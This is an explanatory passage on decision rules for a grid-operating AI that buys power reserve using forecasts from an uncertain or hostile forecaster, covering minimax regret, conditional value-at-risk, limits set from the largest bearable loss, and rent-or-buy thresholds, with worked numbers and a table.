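Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. This rule doesn't help with the grid AI, because holding more reserve is better if a shortfall comes and worse if it doesn't. Beyond this rule, decision theorists disagree about whether to minimize the average cost or guard against the worst case.

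Manski argues for worst-case rules. He says researchers often produce exact predictions by adding assumptions they can't support, because the public rewards firm answers. A receiver that assumes t = 0.7 with no evidence about the forecaster does the same, and its decision may depend entirely on that invented figure. In the grid example, t = 0.7 leads to no reserve and t = 0.6 leads to full reserve. Minimax regret lets the receiver reach a decision without ruling out any credible possibility.

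Supporters of minimizing average cost can reply that a worst-case rule still implies a guess about the risk. Buying 90% of the reserve, like any partial hedge in the basic example, minimizes average cost only if the risk is exactly 10%, which is no more credible than any other guess. A receiver also usually knows something about the risk. Given only the 20% base rate, buying the full reserve is $10,000 cheaper on average than buying 90% of it.

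Resolving the disagreement depends on whether the receiver's evidence can place the risk above or below the break-even probability. If it can, the average-cost rule is hard to fault for a loss the receiver can survive. Otherwise, a precise value of t only adds false confidence. Suppose the evidence shows only that t is between 40% and 90%, so the risk is between 5.6% and 13.6%. Taking the midpoint gives a risk of 9.6% and no reserve, which costs $36,000 too much on average if t is really 40%. Minimax regret gives a 45% hedge, which costs at most $19,800 too much on average for any t in that range.

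There is also a scale between the two positions. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) applies a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. If that share is 100%, the measure is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the worst case. For the grid AI, using the worst 40% of outcomes lowers the break-even probability, the true risk at which it is indifferent between buying and not buying, from 10% to 4%.

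### Setting the limit from the largest bearable loss

A receiver can combine the two approaches by ruling out any loss it could not survive, then minimizing average loss within that limit. The limit doesn't depend on the forecaster, so no forecast can change it.

Let M be the most that the grid can afford to lose in one day, including the cost of reserve. If it covers a share h and a shortfall happens, it pays hC + (1 − h)L. Keeping this at or below M requires

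h ≥ (L − M) / (L − C).

If the grid can bear $300,000, it must always buy at least 78% of the reserve. The forecast then affects only whether it buys the other 22%. This rule limits how much of the reserve depends on the forecaster, whereas Fudenberg and Liang's hedge point limits which cases a report can affect.

The table shows how much the limit increases losses with the calibrated forecaster, and how much it reduces them with a hostile one that forecasts 4% on the dangerous days and 36% on the safe ones.

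| Largest bearable loss | Reserve bought whatever the forecast | Average daily cost, calibrated forecaster | Average daily cost, hostile forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0% | $70,000 | $230,000 |
| $550,000 | 50% | $85,000 | $165,000 |
| $300,000 | 78% | $93,300 | $128,900 |
| $190,000 | 90% | $97,000 | $113,000 |
| $100,000 | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

When several risky days come in a row, the limit has to apply to the whole period. Suppose the grid can bear costs of $1,500,000 over a five-day cold spell. Splitting this evenly allows $300,000 a day, which requires 78% cover every day. A better plan is to follow the forecasts until the first uncovered shortfall, then buy full reserve for the remaining days. The most this can cost is $1,400,000. The plan works only if the grid AI learns of each loss before its next purchase and reserve is still on sale after a shortfall.

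In the rent-or-buy problem, the limit fixes the last possible day to buy. If the grid can spend at most $300,000 on the generator, it can rent for no more than 200 days before paying the $100,000 price. Under the rule of Kumar and colleagues, that day is b/λ, so λ must be at least 0.5. In general, with M in days of rent,

λ ≥ b / (M − b).

The receiver should treat this value of λ as a minimum. If the forecaster's record suggests λ = 0.28, the grid AI should still use 0.5, but if the record suggests 0.7, the grid AI should use 0.7. When M is below $200,000, no value of λ is enough, and the grid AI must buy before day 100 whatever the forecast.

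A receiver may care about the ratio instead, for example because regulators compare its spending with that of other grids. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for any r of 2 or more, the receiver can keep the ratio at or below r by buying at any time between b/(r − 1) and b(r − 1). For a ratio of 3, this is again day 50 to day 200. The grid AI can use the forecast, the forecaster's record and its own attitude to risk to pick a day within that range.

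These limits hold only if the estimate of the loss is correct. If a shortfall would actually cost $2,000,000, a grid with 78% cover would lose about $520,000, not $300,000. The grid AI should therefore get the estimate from its own records and engineers, never from the supplier whose forecast it is hedging against.
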